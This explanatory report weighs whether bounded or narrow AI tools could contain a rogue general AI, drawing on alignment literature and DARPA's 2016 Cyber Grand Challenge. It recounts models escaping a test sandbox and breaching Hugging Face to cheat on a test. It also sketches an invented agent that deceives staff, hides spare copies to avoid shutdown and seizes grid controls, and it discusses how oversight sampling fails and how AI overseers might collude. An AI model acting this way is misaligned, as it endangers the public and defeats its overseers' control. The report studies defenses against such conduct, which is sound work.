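# Whether narrow or bounded AI systems could contain a general misaligned AI

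## What is meant by narrow, bounded and general AI, and by containment

A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour serves goals that conflict with what its developers and users intend. If it operates outside human control, it is a rogue AI, and containment means stopping it from spreading or doing serious harm. Most research on this danger concerns prevention, and much less deals with an AI that has already escaped human control. A basic open design question is whether stopping a rogue AI that can work in almost any field would take a second AI, just as general and just as free to act, or whether specialized and restricted tools would be enough.

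In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test. They entered Hugging Face's systems and took information that raised their score. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that the same behaviour could have done much more in a hospital or a power grid.

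People disagree about how seriously to take the worse cases. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They had only two studies of self-replication, the property that matters most for an AI that spreads, and those studies had conflicting results. They also looked only at models available up to mid-2025, so their verdict is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

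Misalignment and loss of control are separate conditions. Uuk and colleagues point out that an unaligned system might still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. People can also lose control of AI without any rebellion, by handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. In this report, a rogue AI is one that actively works against the people trying to stop it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats such a system as a new, non-human kind of threat actor that sanctions, legal liability and threats of retaliation may not deter. If that is right, defenders cannot rely on deterrence and have to stop the system by technical or physical means.

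### Breadth, agency and freedom to act

Discussions of which AI to use for defense often fail to distinguish generality, agency and autonomy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts "tool AI", meaning specialized systems that people use on specific problems, with "agentic AI", meaning autonomous systems that make decisions for us. This leaves out specialized systems that act autonomously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that plans and carries out tasks of several steps "with little to no human oversight", which makes the lack of oversight part of the definition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, while granting that they are not synonyms. This isn't a problem in its experiments,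 which vary only autonomy, but someone choosing an AI for defense would overlook most of the options by treating these properties as one.

The three properties are these:

- **Breadth of competence** is the range of tasks a system can do well. A narrow system is competent at only one kind of task, such as finding memory errors in code.
- **Agency** is the pursuit of a goal over many steps, with changes of plan when something goes wrong.
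- **Freedom to act without approval** is the extent to which a system's actions take effect before any person has agreed to them.

A general agent pursues goals over many steps and can work in most domains, including unfamiliar ones. It is still general if it must ask permission before every action. A rogue AI is a general agent that has stopped asking for permission.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give some evidence that these properties can vary separately. They grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, goal complexity and generality, which roughly match freedom, agency and breadth, and also on efficacy, meaning how much a system can change the world around it. A Waymo driverless car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 4 for goal complexity but only a 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets a 3 for generality and a 2 for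 autonomy. The car is therefore less general than the chatbot but much more autonomous. The grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgments, and the chatbot is several generations old, but the contrast between a car and a chatbot hardly depends on the exact grades.

The same can be done for four systems that a defender might meet or use:

| System | Breadth of competence | Agency | Freedom to act without approval |
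|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer (a program that feeds random inputs to software to make it fail) | One task | Almost none: it repeats a fixed procedure | Complete, inside a test machine |
| Malware classifier (a program that labels files as harmful or harmless) | One task | None: it judges each file separately | Depends on the settings: it may only raise an alert, or it may lock the file away at once |
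| Language model confined to a patching pipeline (a fixed series of steps for repairing software) | Broad, though the pipeline uses it for one job | Some: it drafts a repair, reads the test results and tries again | Little: a repair goes out only after tests and a maintainer's consent |
| Free-running general agent | Most domains, including unfamiliar ones | High | Complete |

Freedom to act is not dangerous by itself. For example, nobody worries that the fuzzer runs all night without asking anyone. The classifier's freedom is a setting that an administrator can change in a minute without affecting the program's competence. This matters because an attack may proceed at machine speed, that is, faster than a person could review each action beforehand. A defense that waits for approval would then be too late. A defense that acts without approval need not be general, or an agent, since a classifier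 that locks files away without asking is neither.

### Narrow systems and bounded systems

The patching pipeline in the table is hard to classify because it does a narrow job using a model with broader abilities. A language model that can repair a program can usually also write a convincing email, and only the surrounding software restricts it to repairs.

Many defenses that look specialized have this structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists malware classification as one defensive use of AI. Its example of what general-purpose AI could add is Big Sleep, a Google agent that helps researchers find zero-days, which are software flaws that have no fix yet because the maintainers don't know about them. Hugging Face responded to the July attack with the help of a Chinese AI model that it ran on its own machines, according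 to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

For such cases, "bounded" is a more accurate word than "narrow". A bounded system has limits imposed from outside on its task, permissions, resources and running time, however capable or broadly knowledgeable it is. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes advanced AI as a set of services, argues that limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge of the world. The limits can make a large difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the profile of the same underlying model may vary hugely with the environment and tools that people give it. Much of the dispute over "narrow" defenders is therefore about the limits placed on them.

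However, narrowness and bounds protect in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a loss of control: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and its environment gives it the access and permissions to do so. Narrowness removes the capabilities, while bounds leave them in place and remove the access. A fuzzer stays on its test machine because it lacks the ability to leave, but a bounded general model may have that ability, so keeping it contained depends on a sound enclosure.

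The OpenAI models were nominally a bounded system. By Booth's account, the company had put them in what it called a "highly isolated environment", connected only to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and escaped through it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that an environment with such a connection was never truly sealed. In her view, the bounds were badly built, and industries such as nuclear power build better ones by physically disconnecting critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. One escape can't settle which of them is right, but it does show that a bounded system depends on an enclosure somebody has to build and test, and that calling a design bounded doesn't prove the enclosure works.

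### Why a bounded defender would be attractive

The main reason to want a bounded defender is that a general one might itself be misaligned. If a rogue AI exists, some developer has already failed to give an AI the intended goals and failed to notice in time. A general defender would probably come from similar companies using similar training methods, perhaps in a hurry, and its operators would have to give it deep access to the networks it protects. If its goals were also wrong, there would be two rogue AIs, and the second would have administrator privileges. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a plan for handling such emergencies, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers an AI built to hunt down a rogue AI and judges that it would likely need to be as unconstrained as the rogue.

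A person can check a bound on an AI system. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, which argues for keeping AI as a tool, proposes that any autonomous system should have a guarantee limiting its scope of action. The guarantee would include the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number. This standard is demanding, but it seems easier to meet for a rule such as "this program can write to this folder and nowhere else" than for a claim about what a general agent will want next year. The chapter also suggests that several components, none of them close to general intelligence, could be combined into a system that is both general and capable. If so, a defense might be broad without including a general agent.

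Bounded tools can still do harm. A classifier that is allowed to disconnect computers could cut off a hospital by mistake. But its permissions limit the damage, as long as the bounds hold, and it will not plan ways around the people who try to correct it. It is less certain that such tools, even if safe, would be capable enough to contain a general misaligned AI.

### Containment, eradication and the place where the AI acts

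Whether tools are "enough" depends on whether the aim is containment or eradication. Containment succeeds if the rogue AI stops spreading and can do no serious harm, even if some copies survive. Eradication means removing every working copy, which is much harder because an AI model is physically a large file of numbers (its weights), and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start it again. Gruetzemacher accepts survival in a contained state as a first result, but warns that nearly all of the danger returns if people lift the emergency restrictions while the AI still exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that when an AI runs in many places, stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or can also be interrupted. A defense can therefore fully contain the AI in one place without helping to eradicate it.

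Containment also depends on where the AI is when people try to stop it. If it is still inside its developer's systems, the developer owns the machines, holds the weights, and can read the logs and end the job. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training when its agents escaped a test environment again in September 2026. A utility or a bank under attack cannot shut the AI down. Its staff see only the traffic that reaches them and may not know that the attacker is an AI, and the computers running that AI may belong to a third company in another country. The choice between general and bounded defenders arises in this second situation, when the AI is already acting on the world.

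### An invented example: the attack on a power utility

A single case makes the different defenses easier to compare. The following one is invented.

A company has built a general agent to run its purchasing. The agent is misaligned, and it has copied its weights to servers that it rents under false names. It now tries to gain a hold over the electricity supply of one region, so that people will hesitate to shut it down. Its attack on the regional power utility has five steps:

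1. **Remote access.** The agent exploits a zero-day in the software through which the utility's engineers log in from outside.
2. **Office network.** From that foothold it moves through the utility's ordinary office computers.
3. **Deception.** Posing as a colleague, it persuades an employee to grant access that the software would have refused.
4. **Control equipment.** It reaches the machines that switch the power on and off.
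5. **Spare copies.** All the while it keeps copies of itself on servers elsewhere, ready to start if the active ones go down.

The first four steps form a chain, so a defense that stops any one of them keeps the power on for now. None of these defenses affects the spare copies, which the utility can't reach because they are on other people's hardware. Unlike the other steps, the deception in step 3 exploits a weakness in a person, which no software fix will remove.

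The agent needs broad competence because it has to find software flaws, imitate a colleague and understand electrical equipment. A defender guarding one step may need only a small part of that competence. This is the strongest argument for bounded tools, but it holds only as long as the agent keeps to steps that somebody has thought to guard. If someone repairs the flaw in step 1, the agent can look for another, or skip the software and start by phoning the employee.

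## Arguments over whether only a general agent can stop a general agent

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can keep another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024). A superintelligent agent is a general agent vastly better than people at practically every kind of thinking. A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough to impose one's will on the rest of the world despite resistance. Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible but not clearly true, and he wants people to look for ways to make it false.

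He has a practical reason for this. If the hypothesis is true, people can check one superintelligent agent only by building more of them, and human safety then depends on what all of these agents want. They might join forces. Even if they fought each other, each could seize so much power for itself that people ended up with none.

A year later, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that he expects a superintelligence to have strategies that people could not have thought of, or could not recognize while it was carrying them out. Blocking these strategies would take thinking of superhuman quality, but that thinking need not come from an agent like the one it is meant to stop. It might come from a well-organized combination of systems that are less capable, less agentic or more specialized, perhaps with some human work added. This claim is much weaker than the original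 hypothesis, because it requires high capability but leaves open whether an agent is needed. Carlsmith is still very skeptical of any plan that depends on restricting a full superintelligence's options without trusted AI help that is better than human, where "trusted" means that people can safely assume the helper isn't secretly working against them.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that early rogue AIs could well be no stronger than humanity, or weaker. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all. Superhuman defenders would be less necessary against such an AI, because people could recognize more of what it was doing. But *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a Cold Takes blog post, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still win if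 they came to outnumber people and control more resources. Defenders facing that kind of threat would mainly lack numbers, and bounded tools could help because they are as easy to copy as agents.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the hypothesis goes roughly like this:

1. A general attacker can search every route to its goal, including routes that nobody guards.
2. The defender therefore has to answer moves that it did not foresee.
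3. Answering an unforeseen move takes general understanding.
4. Answering it in time takes agency, because people cannot approve each action at machine speed.

The claim about search is the strongest of the four. Carlsmith illustrates it with an example he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which one of two equally skilled robbers has to guard a museum painting that the other is trying to steal. The guard could think of any single method of theft, but there are far too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late. So the attacker can have an advantage without being smarter than the defender.

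The defender may not need to foresee or even understand each move. The guard could fix an alarm to the frame, because every theft ends with the painting leaving the wall. Carlsmith makes a similar point about oversight, that recognizing bad behaviour while it is happening is easier than finding and closing every opening beforehand. The defender does have to foresee the effect it wants to prevent and some point that most routes to that effect must pass through. In the power utility example, an agent that wants to cause a blackout through software must at some point send commands to the control equipment, however it got into the network. A tool that checks those commands has to model switches and loads, but not how an attacker might imitate a colleague on the phone.

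It is harder for a defender to do without general understanding when the attack has no such common point, or when the harmful step looks just like a legitimate one. A command to switch off a line during a storm may be sabotage or good engineering. To tell which, a defender might need the weather report, the repair schedule and some idea of why an engineer would want this now. This is a reason for the defender to have broad competence, but not yet a reason for it to be an agent, since a broad model could judge the command and do nothing else.

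The claim that speed requires agency is the weakest. Carlsmith describes two ways oversight can come too late. Overseers may check too little. If an AI needs only five bad actions to escape and its overseers check one action in a thousand, it has about a 99.5 percent chance (0.999^5) of avoiding every check. Overseers may also react too slowly. If the AI needs a thousand bad actions, the same rate of checking would catch at least one about 63 percent of the time, but this is useless if the AI finishes before anyone reacts. More checking and automatic reactions would address both problems. Carlsmith expects that once trusted automated overseers exist, the main constraint will be how much computing power people are willing to devote to them. Such an overseer, like the malware classifier, needs freedom to act without approval, but it doesn't need agency.

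The claim still has some merit. A rogue AI may probe a network for weeks and change its approach after each failure. A defender that treats every alert as a new event would miss the pattern, so it helps if the defender remembers earlier alerts, forms a theory about the intruder and revises its plan. Such a defender is an agent by the definition used here, but it can be limited to one network, one purpose and a fixed period, which makes it a bounded agent rather than an unrestricted general one.

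### Ashby's law of requisite variety

There is an older and more precise version of the idea that a defender must match its attacker. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he set out the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different states that something can take, and it is often convenient to count it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number. By Ashby's law, a controller can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows:

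number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

When the quantities are measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Suppose an attacker has sixteen equally likely attacks (4 bits, since 2^4 = 16) and the defender has four responses (2 bits). At least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 outcomes remain, or 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

The law assumes that the same response to two different attacks leads to two different outcomes. Because the defender wants one particular outcome, each response works against at most one attack. With four responses, the defender can therefore succeed against at most four of the sixteen attacks, or a quarter of them.

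Now suppose the defender puts up a barrier that rules out twelve of the attacks. The utility might remove remote login altogether, for example, so that flaws in the login software no longer matter. Four attacks remain, and four responses can match them one to one, provided they are the right four. The number of possible outcomes can then fall to one without the defender becoming cleverer or gaining new responses. In Ashby's arithmetic, taking two bits away from the attacker has the same effect as adding two bits to the defender.

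The assumption that different attacks need different responses is often false in security. Suppose that disconnecting the control equipment from the network defeats thirteen of the sixteen attacks, and that each of the other three responses defeats one of the remaining three. Four responses are then enough for all sixteen attacks, even without a barrier. Disconnecting the equipment is a blunt response that also cuts off the utility's engineers, but the example shows that the law does not imply that a general attacker requires a general defender. Whether one is required depends on how many attacks the same response can defeat, which is a factual question.

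A defense can also have great variety without being general, even if each part of it does only one job. A tool with four settings has sixteen possible sequences if it can act twice in a row, and a thousand simple tools have more combinations than anybody could list.

A general attacker causes trouble mainly because it may invent new attacks, whereas Ashby's calculation starts from a known set of disturbances. Each time the number of possible attacks doubles, the defender has to double its responses or find a barrier that blocks half the attacks, unless the old responses happen to work against the new attacks. Designing these additions requires broad understanding, but it need not happen during the attack. A capable model in a closed environment could study the new attack and draft a rule for people to test and install in much simpler defensive tools. This works if new kinds of attack arrive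 more slowly than the defenders can design and install responses.

### Copying the attacker or stopping it

A different argument for matching the attacker concerns influence over the future. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world in which unaligned AIs control 1 percent of resources and people control the other 99 percent. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. If the assumption holds, one can divide humanity into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AIs. By symmetry, each group ends up with as much influence as the AIs, so people keep 99 percent. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor.

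The conclusion is comforting, but it holds only if the defenders can copy the AI's strategy. If that strategy is to build even more capable AIs and put them to work earning money, the defenders need equally capable AIs that work for them. Christiano considers misalignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building smart AIs would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

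Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's alignment proposals, argued in the comments under the post that people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand, and that some of an AI's strategies may be too complex or subtle for them. He sees a fundamental tension between respecting users' wishes, including their mistakes, and keeping up with a rival AI that has no users. A defender that copies the attacker's methods therefore faces pressure to be general and to need less and less permission from its users.

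Copying has limits even for a perfect general agent. Christiano lists eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail, and several of them involve moves that only one side can use:

- An AI could threaten to release an engineered plague. People can't usefully make the same threat in return, because the AI doesn't get sick.
- A small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything. The majority gains nothing by copying that.
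- An AI could spend all its resources on gaining influence while people spent only a tenth of theirs and lived on the rest. Its share of influence might then be about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

A general defender would have to counter the first two threats by making them harder to carry out, as specialized defenses also try to do. For example, better air filtration reduces the harm from an engineered plague whether or not anybody understands the AI that made it.

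Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing is not really true but is close enough to the truth to serve as a working assumption. He adds that a large coalition of people doesn't have to copy anything, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. This remark seems more important for the choice of defenders than the assumption itself, because defenders with quite ordinary abilities may be able to stop an opponent they aren't capable enough to copy. For example, a bank can stop a rogue AI from getting rich through accounts in false names by refusing customers who can't prove who they are, even if the AI is better than the bank at making money. But the majority first has to notice the problem and agree to act, and a rogue AI would try to prevent both.

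### Whether weak systems could end the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made one of the best-known arguments against relying on weak systems in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Yudkowsky assumes that even if one careful developer builds a safe AGI, another will soon build a lethal one. The careful developer must therefore use its AI for a "pivotal act", one that prevents everybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He claims that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to do this. His evidence is that nobody has named a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform. If a weak AI could do the job, he argues, people could probably do it already. He illustrates the power required with the example of destroying all the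 world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, though he does not propose doing that.

Yudkowsky's claim concerns a harder task than containment. A pivotal act has to end the danger from all future AIs, whereas a utility under attack only has to keep one rogue AI away from the power grid. The failure to name a weak pivotal act is some evidence that none exists. But people were searching for a single decisive act, and that search would overlook many small improvements that aren't decisive alone. Carlsmith hopes for such gradual progress. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them, but strong enough to make civilization far more competent. People could use these AIs to improve their defenses and their understanding of alignment before building the next generation.

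Yudkowsky's remaining point is that containment has to keep working for as long as anybody can build a dangerous AI. Defenses with an independent 95 percent chance of holding each year have only a 36 percent chance of holding for twenty years. Gradual defenses therefore have to keep improving, or something else, not necessarily an AI, has to reduce the number of dangerous AIs. *The Problem* argues that building superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, but that governments could still avert catastrophe with sufficiently aggressive policy. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about what a weak AI could do, but it means that a lack of weak pivotal acts would not by itself make a strong AI necessary.

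Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to defend the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, resources for defense are limited, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, which leaves extreme options such as forcibly preventing the creation of all AGIs, building defenses on a massive scale, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they would not let people correct them or shut them down.

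The law creates a similar obstacle. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. If a rogue AI keeps its spare copies on a rented server in another country, the defending AI may know where they are but have no legal right to break in. The article raises this as an objection to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, that good AIs will stop bad ones.

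These objections weaken the case for general defenders over bounded ones. An AGI that must obey the law, runs on a limited budget and isn't fully trusted by its owners is in practice a bounded system. To get the full advantage of a general agent, people would have to remove most of these limits and, in the extreme case, give up the ability to correct it. However, Byrnes's worry that attack is easier than defense doesn't favor bounded tools, since they would face the same imbalance with less capability to make up for it.

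### Drexler's prepared world

Eric Drexler makes the most developed case against the hypothesis. He thinks defenders could be superintelligent without being agents. He starts by distinguishing superpowers from supercapabilities, which he thinks Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) blurs together. Bostrom's superpowers include hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. An agent has one of these only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. A supercapability only has to be enormous by present standards.

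Drexler argues that superintelligence reliably brings supercapabilities, but that it brings a decisive strategic advantage only if the rest of the world has failed to prepare. For example, an AI that can find software flaws a thousand times faster than any person has a supercapability. Whether it also has a superpower depends on how others have prepared. If the people who maintain the software have already checked it with equally fast tools, the AI may find very little.

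Drexler describes what preparation would involve under four conditions:

1. **Design contests between attack and defense.** Superintelligent-level systems devise attacks, and others devise ways to block them. The simulations should err in the attacker's favour about what is physically possible, while the defenders get far greater resources.
2. **Early deployment.** People put the resulting security services in place before they face dangerous agents, with more physical and computing resources than the contests suggest are necessary.
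3. **Physical surveillance.** The services collect enough information to set a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could physically do.
4. **Physical security measures.** The services act in time to forestall threats. Crude measures might require strict limits on what everyone may own or do, and Drexler expects well-designed ones to be milder.

The first two conditions address the problem of unforeseen moves by having the defenders try to discover those moves themselves, with much more time and equipment than the attacker will have. The other two make guessing the attacker's plan less important, because whatever an AI intends, it needs hardware, energy and materials to do physical harm, and surveillance can focus on those. Drexler adds that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security, which would limit even a superb hacker.

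Drexler also expects the world's combined AI abilities to greatly exceed those of any single system, and he rejects the usual picture of one boxed AI surrounded by humans. Whoever can build one powerful AI can run many copies of it, train them on different data and use some to check the others. He thinks competition between these systems can prevent collusion, and he expects competition between companies or countries to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

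Carlsmith is less confident about collusion. A superintelligence might have superhuman ways of winning over the AIs that oversee it, and people would then need superhuman help to detect the collusion too. His partial remedies include showing the overseers fake bad actions to see whether they report them, limiting the channels of communication, and rephrasing messages to destroy hidden signals. He calls relying on overseers that might collude an "extremely dicey game". He concedes that direct collusion becomes less realistic when the defenders are far away and have separate jobs. For example, an AI that fixes security flaws at a biology laboratory in Indonesia is not an obvious accomplice for a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers. This favours many separate defenders over a single powerful one.

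The defenders in Drexler's argument are superintelligent services. He limits their agency and tasks but not their capability, and he explicitly gives them overwhelming resources. If he is right, stopping a superintelligent agent doesn't take another superintelligent agent, but it may well take superintelligence. His argument is often mistakenly read as support for simple tools, but he doesn't show that fuzzers, malware classifiers and careful administrators would be enough. He and Carlsmith largely agree on this point.

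The plan also depends heavily on Drexler's assumptions that the services can exist before the dangerous agents do and that nobody interferes while people set them up. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, but they did it before anyone had built defenses on anything like this scale. Monitoring everyone who might acquire dangerous physical capabilities would also be a huge political undertaking, which people could refuse for good reasons. Drexler presents the plan as an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore. It gives good reason to think the hypothesis could be false in a well-prepared world, but much less reason to think it is false today.

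### The coverage problem

The coverage problem is that a narrow defender, however good, protects only one field, so a general agent can switch to whichever field has the worst defenses. If it fails to break into a utility's software, for example, it can try to bribe an employee, buy a supplier, spread a disease among the operators or persuade the public to accept its demands.

Carlsmith writes that people would have to secure computer systems and access to critical infrastructure, and protect themselves against biological attack and manipulation by AI. He also wants the economy and public debate to contain enough helpful AI that a rogue system would have few easy opportunities to gain money or influence. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds physical attacks on the defenders, such as drone or missile strikes on the data centers that house rival AIs and on the people who control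 them, and remarks that explosions are harder to stop than to set off. A general defender that ran in one data center would be an obvious target for such strikes.

Persuasion is especially hard to defend against. Christiano notes that if an AI takes its goals from what a certain person wants, an attacker can change that person's mind instead of defeating the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strictly controlled conditions, but most would find that too restrictive. A general defender would have the same weakness as long as it took orders from people.

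The chance of containing an attacker falls with the number of routes open to it and rises with the number of guarded steps on each route, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has five routes to its goal, each route has four steps, and the defenders stop each step half the time, independently of the others. The attacker gets through any one route with probability (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. If it tries all five, the defenses hold with probability (15/16)^5, or about 72 percent. Adding two more guarded steps to every route raises this to about 92 percent. But if there is a sixth route that nobody guards, the probability falls to zero, however good the defenses on the other five are.

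So the coverage problem is a strong reason to want breadth in the defense as a whole, but a weaker reason to want it in any single defender. Societies already protect themselves with specialists, such as bank fraud investigators and epidemiologists. Bounded tools could cover many fields in the same way, each with only the access its job requires.

Specialists have more trouble catching a plan that spans several fields. A rogue AI might earn money through small frauds, use it to hire a contract laboratory and talk a technician there into skipping a check. The bank sees a few odd payments, the laboratory sees a new customer and the technician's manager sees nothing. Connecting these events takes broad knowledge, but not the power to freeze accounts or close laboratories. A capable model could read reports from all of these fields and send warnings to people who decide what to do. It would be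 general in competence but still bounded, because it would be permitted only to write warnings.

People also can't easily tell whether the defenses cover everything. Carlsmith recommends stress tests in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to break through. The team can do this fairly safely by attempting the steps of an escape one at a time, so that no single success lets anything out. But the red team needs to be about as capable as the AI that people are worried about, and even then its failure doesn't prove that the AI would fail. If Bob can't escape from a prison, that is some evidence that Fred, who is equally smart, can't either, but Fred may think of something that Bob didn't. More varied red teams can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, and a general defender would be subject to it too.

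Switching fields does slow the attacker. Growing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and days or weeks of work, and buying a company involves lawyers and signatures. In fields like these, people often have time to review a defender's proposed actions, so the defender needs little freedom to act alone. Persuasion can be faster, but people still take time to change their minds. The case for a defender that acts without approval is strongest in software, where an attack can run from beginning to end at machine speed.

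## Machines defending software against machines: the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Software was also the first field in which people tried leaving the whole defense to machines. In 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, opened the Cyber Grand Challenge. It was a contest for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA held it because people did this work too slowly. DARPA (2016) cited analysts' estimates that such flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average. It gave the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it.

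The University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports 104 teams at the start and 28 in the main qualifying event in June 2015. Seven teams reached the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which lasted just over nine hours. The official record, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, gives 96 rounds. Some accounts give 95, apparently because the rounds are numbered from zero.

### The rules of the final

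Each of these narrow systems ran on its own rack of computers, with no connection to the outside world, and its builders could not touch it once play began. DARPA supplied 82 programs that were new to all the systems, each with flaws its author had put in on purpose. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, which accepted only seven kinds of request from them and did not let them open files. Team Shellphish, one of the finalists, judged in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest feasible. GrammaTech, a company behind another finalist, mentions a second benefit in *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, that the systems would have been useless if they had escaped.

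A round lasted at least five minutes and went like this:

1. The organizers gave every system identical copies of the programs in play, usually about fifteen at a time.
2. Each system looked for flaws. To demonstrate one, it submitted a proof of vulnerability, an attack that either took control of a rival's copy or read four bytes of secret data from its memory.
3. A system could replace its own copies with patched ones. The organizers showed every patched copy to all the rivals, so a patch that merely hid a flaw was open to attack.
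4. The organizers ran the attacks, mixed in with ordinary requests, and scored each copy.

Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, gives the scoring rule for one program in one round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked at a reasonable speed. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of rivals, out of six, whose copies the system had successfully attacked. Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round, which made both availability and the score for that round zero.

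Suppose a program stays in play for twenty rounds and the system defending it has found no attack of its own. If the system leaves the program alone and nobody exploits it, the program earns 20 × 200 = 4,000 points. If the system patches it immediately and the patch slows it enough to reduce availability to 0.9, the program earns nothing for one round and 180 points for each of the other nineteen, or 3,420. The patch therefore lowers the score by 580 points. Since the program loses 100 points in each round of successful attack, the patch is worth installing only if it prevents at least six such rounds. Even a perfect patch loses the 200 points for the one missed round, so it has to prevent more than two rounds of attack.

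DARPA chose these scoring weights, which would be wrong for most real defenders. A power utility, for example, might accept a week without remote login to avoid a single break-in. But it would still have to weigh the interruption against the risk, and a defender that ignored the interruption would do the job badly.

### How Mayhem found flaws

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which calculates an input that will reach a chosen part of a program.

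The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Suppose a program continues only if a message begins with a particular four-byte password. A fuzzer guessing at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding it on each try. Symbolic execution treats the message as an unknown quantity, follows the program's instructions and records the condition that each branch imposes. A solver then computes a message that satisfies all the conditions, including the password. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so thirty branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths. Symbolic execution alone therefore has too many paths to explore in a large program, while a fuzzer can run the same program very quickly.

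Mayhem passed work between fuzzing and symbolic execution. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing found 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem discovered and symbolic execution found 33 percent. These figures understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often got past a difficult check and the fuzzer then found the flaw behind it. Brumley co-founded ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, but rivals had reached the same design independently. Mechanical Phish, the Shellphish team's system, also used symbolic execution to get its fuzzer into new parts of a program, to turn crashes into working attacks, and to detect leaks of secret data that caused no crash.

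### When to patch

Mayhem could produce several patches for a program. Some added general protections that make many kinds of attack harder, and others inserted a check where Mayhem had found a bug. It tested each version for speed and correct behaviour, then chose whether to install one or keep the flawed original.

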